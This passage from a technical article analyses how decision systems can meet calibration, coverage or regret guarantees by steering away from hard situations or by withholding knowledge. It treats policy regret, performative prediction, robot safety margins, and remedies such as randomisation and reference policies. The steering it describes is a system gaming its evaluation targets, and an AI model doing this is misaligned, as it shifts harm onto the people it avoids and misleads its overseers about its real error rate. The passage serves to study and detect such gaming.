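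Some of the guarantees also set a lower limit on the error rate. A conformal controller would respond to the 1% error rate by making the system more aggressive, and threshold calibration would narrow its prediction sets, until about 5% of easy rounds had errors. The system would then meet even a two-sided target without entering a hard situation. It would also have narrower sets or make bolder decisions than a system that faces hard rounds too, so a designer who rewards these qualities gives it a reason to steer into easy situations.

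### Why more events do not help

For any event, the error rate is a weighted average:

error rate = Σ over situations (share of the event's rounds in that situation × error rate there).

Conditioning on actions limits this sum for each action. Conditioning on actions and situations together limits each error rate inside the sum. In both cases, the system still controls how often each situation occurs.

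Most of the guarantees can be written as "the number of errors in event E is at most α times the number of rounds in E, plus some slack". If E never occurs, there are no errors to count and the guarantee holds automatically. Conditioning on more events adds more guarantees of this form, and a system can satisfy each one by ensuring that its event never occurs.

The combined events also depend on how someone defines "hard". Suppose a hospital defines hard cases as those on a busy ward, but most patients on that ward are easy. The 13.8% limit then applies again within the ward, so the system can meet a 5% target there as long as fewer than 13.8% of its patients on the ward are truly hard.

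A designer can instead assign a loss to avoidance, like the fixed loss for "I don't know" in decision calibration. This prevents avoidance only if the loss is large enough. If the loss is 0.2 per avoided situation, a system that expects to lose 0.3 in a hard situation still does better by avoiding it.

### Comparing with what would have happened

Swap regret has a similar blind spot, because it evaluates alternative actions on the outcomes that actually occurred. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain the problem by letting the loss in round t depend on every action so far. They write it as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). If the system played X₁, …, Xₜ, ordinary regret about not always having played y is the expected value of

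Σₜ [fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)].

The second term describes an odd situation in which the world reacts to the system's real past actions, but the system plays y in round t. Policy regret replaces that term with fₜ(y, …, y), the loss if the system had played y all along.

A system can keep ordinary regret low by choosing well, or by causing situations in which every action does badly. Arora and colleagues describe the second route as learning "how to make its competitors look bad". The hospital in the earlier example did this by always giving quick care, which led to only hard days.

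Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret. In the hospital example, always giving thorough care has no policy regret but an ordinary regret of 1 per day. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also considers whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. If the algorithm's first action is y with probability p, an adversary can set every later loss to 1 if that action was y and to 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then p in every later round, whereas always playing any other action would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret is zero because later actions don't affect the losses.

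Arora and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the world reacts only to the last m actions. They take any algorithm with low ordinary regret, make it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds, and give it the block's average loss as the loss for a single round. Actions from earlier blocks no longer affect the loss after the first m rounds, so most of the block shows the effect of repeating the current action.

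In the hospital example, m is one day. With ten-day blocks, thorough care earns 50 after a thorough block and 46 after a quick one, while quick care earns 24 and 20. Thorough care is ahead by 26 in both situations, although quick care earns 1 more on any single day. Even two-day blocks are long enough to show that thorough care is better.

If R(J) bounds the ordinary regret over J rounds, policy regret over T rounds is at most

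τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Long blocks reduce the middle term but leave fewer blocks to learn from. With two actions, m = 1, losses between 0 and 1, and the standard algorithm the paper uses, its formula gives a block length of about ten for 10,000 rounds. The bound on average policy regret is 0.20 per round, compared with 0.03 for ordinary regret without blocks. After a million rounds, with blocks of 47, the policy regret bound falls to 0.04.

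However, policy regret discourages steering only if the loss includes the harm to the people or tasks that the system avoided. If the loss counts only errors, Case C has an average loss of 1%, and the systems in Cases A and B would incur policy regret for not avoiding hard situations too. Policy regret discourages steering in the hospital example because the payoffs measure how the patients fared.

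### Counterfactual internal regret

Ordinary regret has a different weakness when agents know more than they reveal. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, study a principal who repeatedly sets a policy and an agent who responds to it. In their main example, a drug company designs clinical trials, and a regulator approves or rejects each drug after seeing the trial result.

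A hypothetical regulator must judge 100 drugs, half of them good, under either of two trial designs. Neither design reveals anything about quality, but the regulator happens to know which drugs are good. Under one design it uses this knowledge and decides correctly 100 times, while under the other it approves everything and is right 50 times. Approving everything still leaves it with no external regret, because no fixed response would have been right more often. It also has no internal regret (essentially swap regret), because it used only one response.

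Counterfactual internal regret sets a higher standard by letting the comparison depend on what the agent would have done under each alternative policy. The regulator's decisions under the informative-looking design separate good drugs from bad ones, so a rule based on them would have been right all 100 times. The regulator's counterfactual internal regret under the other design is therefore 0.5 per drug. Camara and colleagues compare the ordinary measures to giving a hare an hour to run a mile, which leaves it free to run in circles.

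This measure can detect a system that holds back knowledge under some policies, but it does not detect steering, because it changes the principal's policy and keeps the sequence of good and bad drugs fixed. Camara and colleagues also restrict the principal to mechanisms that ignore the agent's past responses. Ordinary regret and policy regret then coincide for the agent, because its actions don't affect the situations it will face. A system that steers does affect those situations, so this restriction rules out steering. The principal also normally can't observe what the agent would have done under another policy.

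### When decisions change the data

Performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes this influence. Deploying a predictor f changes the distribution of future data to D(f). The predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has lower expected loss on D(f), so retraining on data from D(f) would leave it unchanged.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when prediction sets can have correct coverage at such a stable point. They measure the strength of the feedback by a number L, where changing the predictor by a distance d changes the probability of any event by at most Ld. If a predictor is within ε of the stable one, and the user calibrates it on fresh data collected after deployment, its sets have coverage of at least 1 − α − Lε at the stable point.

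Their lending example gives L a concrete meaning. A bank lends to applicants whose credit score is above a threshold, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by λ. Moving the threshold affects only the applicants whose decision changes. If the density of scores is at most B, then L = λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, L is 0.4, so a threshold 0.05 away from its stable value reduces coverage by at most 2 percentage points.

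When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative sets with correct coverage in every environment. If the actual rate of an outcome is always slightly above the predicted rate, whatever the prediction, retraining pushes the prediction up towards 100%. If the actual rate is always slightly below, retraining pushes the prediction down towards 0%. These two environments are almost indistinguishable in any finite sample, but an informative set that is correct near 100% is wrong near 0%.

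When L is below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro find that the data needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it takes four times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. In their simulations, the number of cases needed to keep excess miscoverage below 2 percentage points rose from about 200 without feedback to about 1,300 at L = 0.7. However, their formal lower bound averages coverage over an algorithm's runs and requires only that some fixed share of the sets be informative. As stated, the bound fails when that share is α or less, because the known strategy of mixing full and empty sets gives the right average coverage in any environment.

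Correct coverage at a stable point also doesn't show whether that point is good. A system that avoids all hard situations may be stable, because its data contain no hard cases to learn from. Another stable point may include many hard cases, and prediction sets can have correct coverage at both. Choosing the predictor with the lowest error on its own data would make matters worse, because that criterion favours Case C.

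*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by controlling the expected loss on the data that a threshold itself produces. Its algorithm starts at a threshold that is certain to be safe and relaxes it in steps. It limits each step so that the measured loss, a margin for sampling error and a margin for the effect of the change on people's behaviour add up to no more than the target.

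The safe starting threshold would meet any target on its own, but it's useless. In credit scoring, for example, it approves nobody automatically. Li and colleagues therefore also require the final loss to be no more than a chosen amount below the target. In a simulation where applicants lowered their predicted risk to get approved, the target was 30% and the permitted shortfall was 8.2 percentage points. The final loss stayed within both limits when the margin for changed behaviour was large enough.

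Such a lower limit rules out extreme caution but not steering. If the system in Case C needed an error rate of at least 4%, it could reach that by entering hard situations in about 10% of rounds, or by making more errors in easy ones.

### Robots and the people around them

Work on robots shows how a cautious system can distort its own calibration. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a safety margin around it. The researchers score each whole trajectory as one case, using the largest prediction error at any time step. After 1,000 trajectories, they recalibrate the margin and plan a new route.

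Under ordinary recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes before recovering, although the target was 90%. The first margin was very large, so the car presumably stayed far enough away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. The errors measured with that margin were small, so the new margin was too narrow once the car drove closer.

Their remedy adds an allowance for the change of policy. If q is the margin that the latest data call for, r is the current margin, and κ bounds how strongly a change in the margin feeds back into the pedestrian's behaviour, the next margin when q is below r is

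(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a second test with quadcopters, q was about 1.31 metres, r was 8 and κ was 0.6, so the margin fell only to about 3.8 metres in the first step. Coverage stayed at or above 90% in both tests. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence because the other aircraft had learned to keep clear and every method avoided all collisions. The proof that the margin converges also doesn't apply to this test, because it requires κ to be below 1/3.

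Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a similar loop without the extra allowance. Their method converges if the margin's sensitivity to the data, multiplied by the data's sensitivity to the margin, is below 1. They aim for a guarantee that holds once the process settles. In simulation, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the earlier approach, which includes the allowance, to teams of robots.

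These methods make coverage valid for the behaviour the robot causes. A separate cost function determines the choice of behaviour, and in the car simulation it includes the distance to the goal. If that function ignored the goal, a parked car would satisfy the guarantee.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for Case B is to group rounds by both action and situation. Someone must record the situation before the system acts, or the system could influence the label. Each group then has less data. With four such groups in 1,000 rounds and two possible outcomes, the bound of Noarov and colleagues allows a bias of about 63 percentage points for a group with 50 rounds, if its unstated constant is 1. An audit is more sensitive, since 15 errors in 50 rounds are far more than the 2.5 that the target allows.

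In a long task, however, even the situation just before an action may result from earlier steering. It is safer to condition on the situation at the start of the task and count everything that follows as one case. A delivery robot that receives 200 difficult addresses would then be evaluated on all 200, and an undelivered parcel would count as a failure even if the robot never entered a difficult street. Researchers do the same in clinical trials when they analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned, whatever treatment they received.

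Measuring failures per task instead of per round leaves far fewer cases. If a task takes 50 rounds, 10,000 rounds contain 200 tasks, and the standard error of a 5% failure rate is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for 10,000 independent rounds. The target error rate also needs rethinking, because a system with a 1% chance of error in each round makes at least one error in about 40% of such tasks. The system can still influence which tasks it gets next, for example if customers stop sending difficult parcels.

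A minimum rate of acting deals with Case C directly. If about 20% of rounds would normally be hard, the designer can require the system to enter hard situations in at least 20% of rounds and to keep its error rate there below 5%. But the right rate is hard to know and may change from month to month. A quota can also force the system to act when it shouldn't, such as by operating on a patient who doesn't need surgery. And the system can fill its quota with the mildest cases that count as hard.

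Randomised assignment takes some of these choices away from the system. A designer might send it into a hard situation in a random 2% of rounds. Estimating a 30% error rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 323 hard rounds, which would take about 16,000 rounds in total to collect. The system would make about 97 errors in those hard rounds, compared with 3 in the same number of easy rounds. This may be acceptable for a chatbot's answers or in a simulator, but not for surgery. The designer also has to randomise the checks that reveal mistakes, or the system could still avoid learning the outcomes.

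A reference policy, such as the current practice of human doctors, provides a standard for how often hard situations should occur. Suppose the operator gives a random 100 of 1,000 tasks to the reference policy and the other 900 to the system. Hard situations occur in 20 of the reference policy's tasks (20%) and 90 of the system's (10%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. This is good evidence that the system enters fewer hard situations, but getting it required giving 100 tasks to a policy that may be worse.

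*Conformal Policy Control* limits how far the new policy can depart from the reference policy. For each action, it caps the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's. The method estimates the risk of each cap from weighted data collected under the reference policy. It starts near the reference policy and raises the cap only while the estimated risk at every cap tried so far stays within the allowed limit. To apply the cap, the system draws actions and rejects some at random.

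In the paper's tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that were impossible to make. But the method assumes that the world stays the same and that the policy doesn't affect which situations arise. Treating each whole task as a single action would remove the second assumption, but the ratios for the steps in a task would then multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of ten actions in a task, that task has a weight of about 58, and a few such tasks can dominate the estimate.

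The cap also limits changes from the reference policy whether they lead to easier or harder situations. If the reference policy avoids difficult patients, the new policy would also avoid them.

### When avoiding hard situations is right

Avoiding hard situations can be the right choice. A robot should keep out of a dense crowd if there is another way, and a family doctor should refer a patient who needs a specialist. In the hospital example, thorough care was the better policy because it made the following days easy. A rule that penalized every fall in the number of hard situations would also penalize systems for preventing problems.

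The difference appears in the outcomes of all the original cases, including those the system no longer handles. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 200 of them hard, and the hospital's error rates are 1% and 30% as before.

| What the hospital does with the 200 hard cases | Errors among its own patients | Errors among all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treats them | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) | 68 |
| Sends them to a hospital that is no better | 8 of 800 (1%) | 68 |
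| Sends them to specialists with a 10% error rate | 8 of 800 (1%) | 28 |
| Prevents the complications that make them hard | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 |

The hospital's own recorded error rate is 1% in each of the last three rows, which would satisfy every guarantee in the comparison at a 5% target. Only the last column distinguishes the hospital that moves its errors elsewhere from the two that reduce them, and filling in that column requires following up the patients who left.

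Error counts may not be enough either, because avoiding hard situations can cause harm that doesn't count as an error. A patient may wait months for the specialist, and a robot may take an hour to go round the crowd. The comparison therefore needs to measure, for every original case, an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as survival after a year or delivery on time. If the operator randomly assigns a share of cases to the reference policy, they can compare the system with that policy on both the frequency of hard situations and the final outcomes. If hard situations are less frequent under the system, equal or better outcomes suggest good judgement, and worse outcomes suggest steering.

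When outcomes take years to appear, an operator can instead look for evidence of why the system avoids hard situations. The operator could choose tasks at random, exclude errors in hard situations from the coverage target for those tasks, and tell the system in advance. A system that avoids these situations because they are dangerous would still have that reason to avoid them. If it starts entering them as soon as the errors no longer count, it was probably avoiding them to meet the target.
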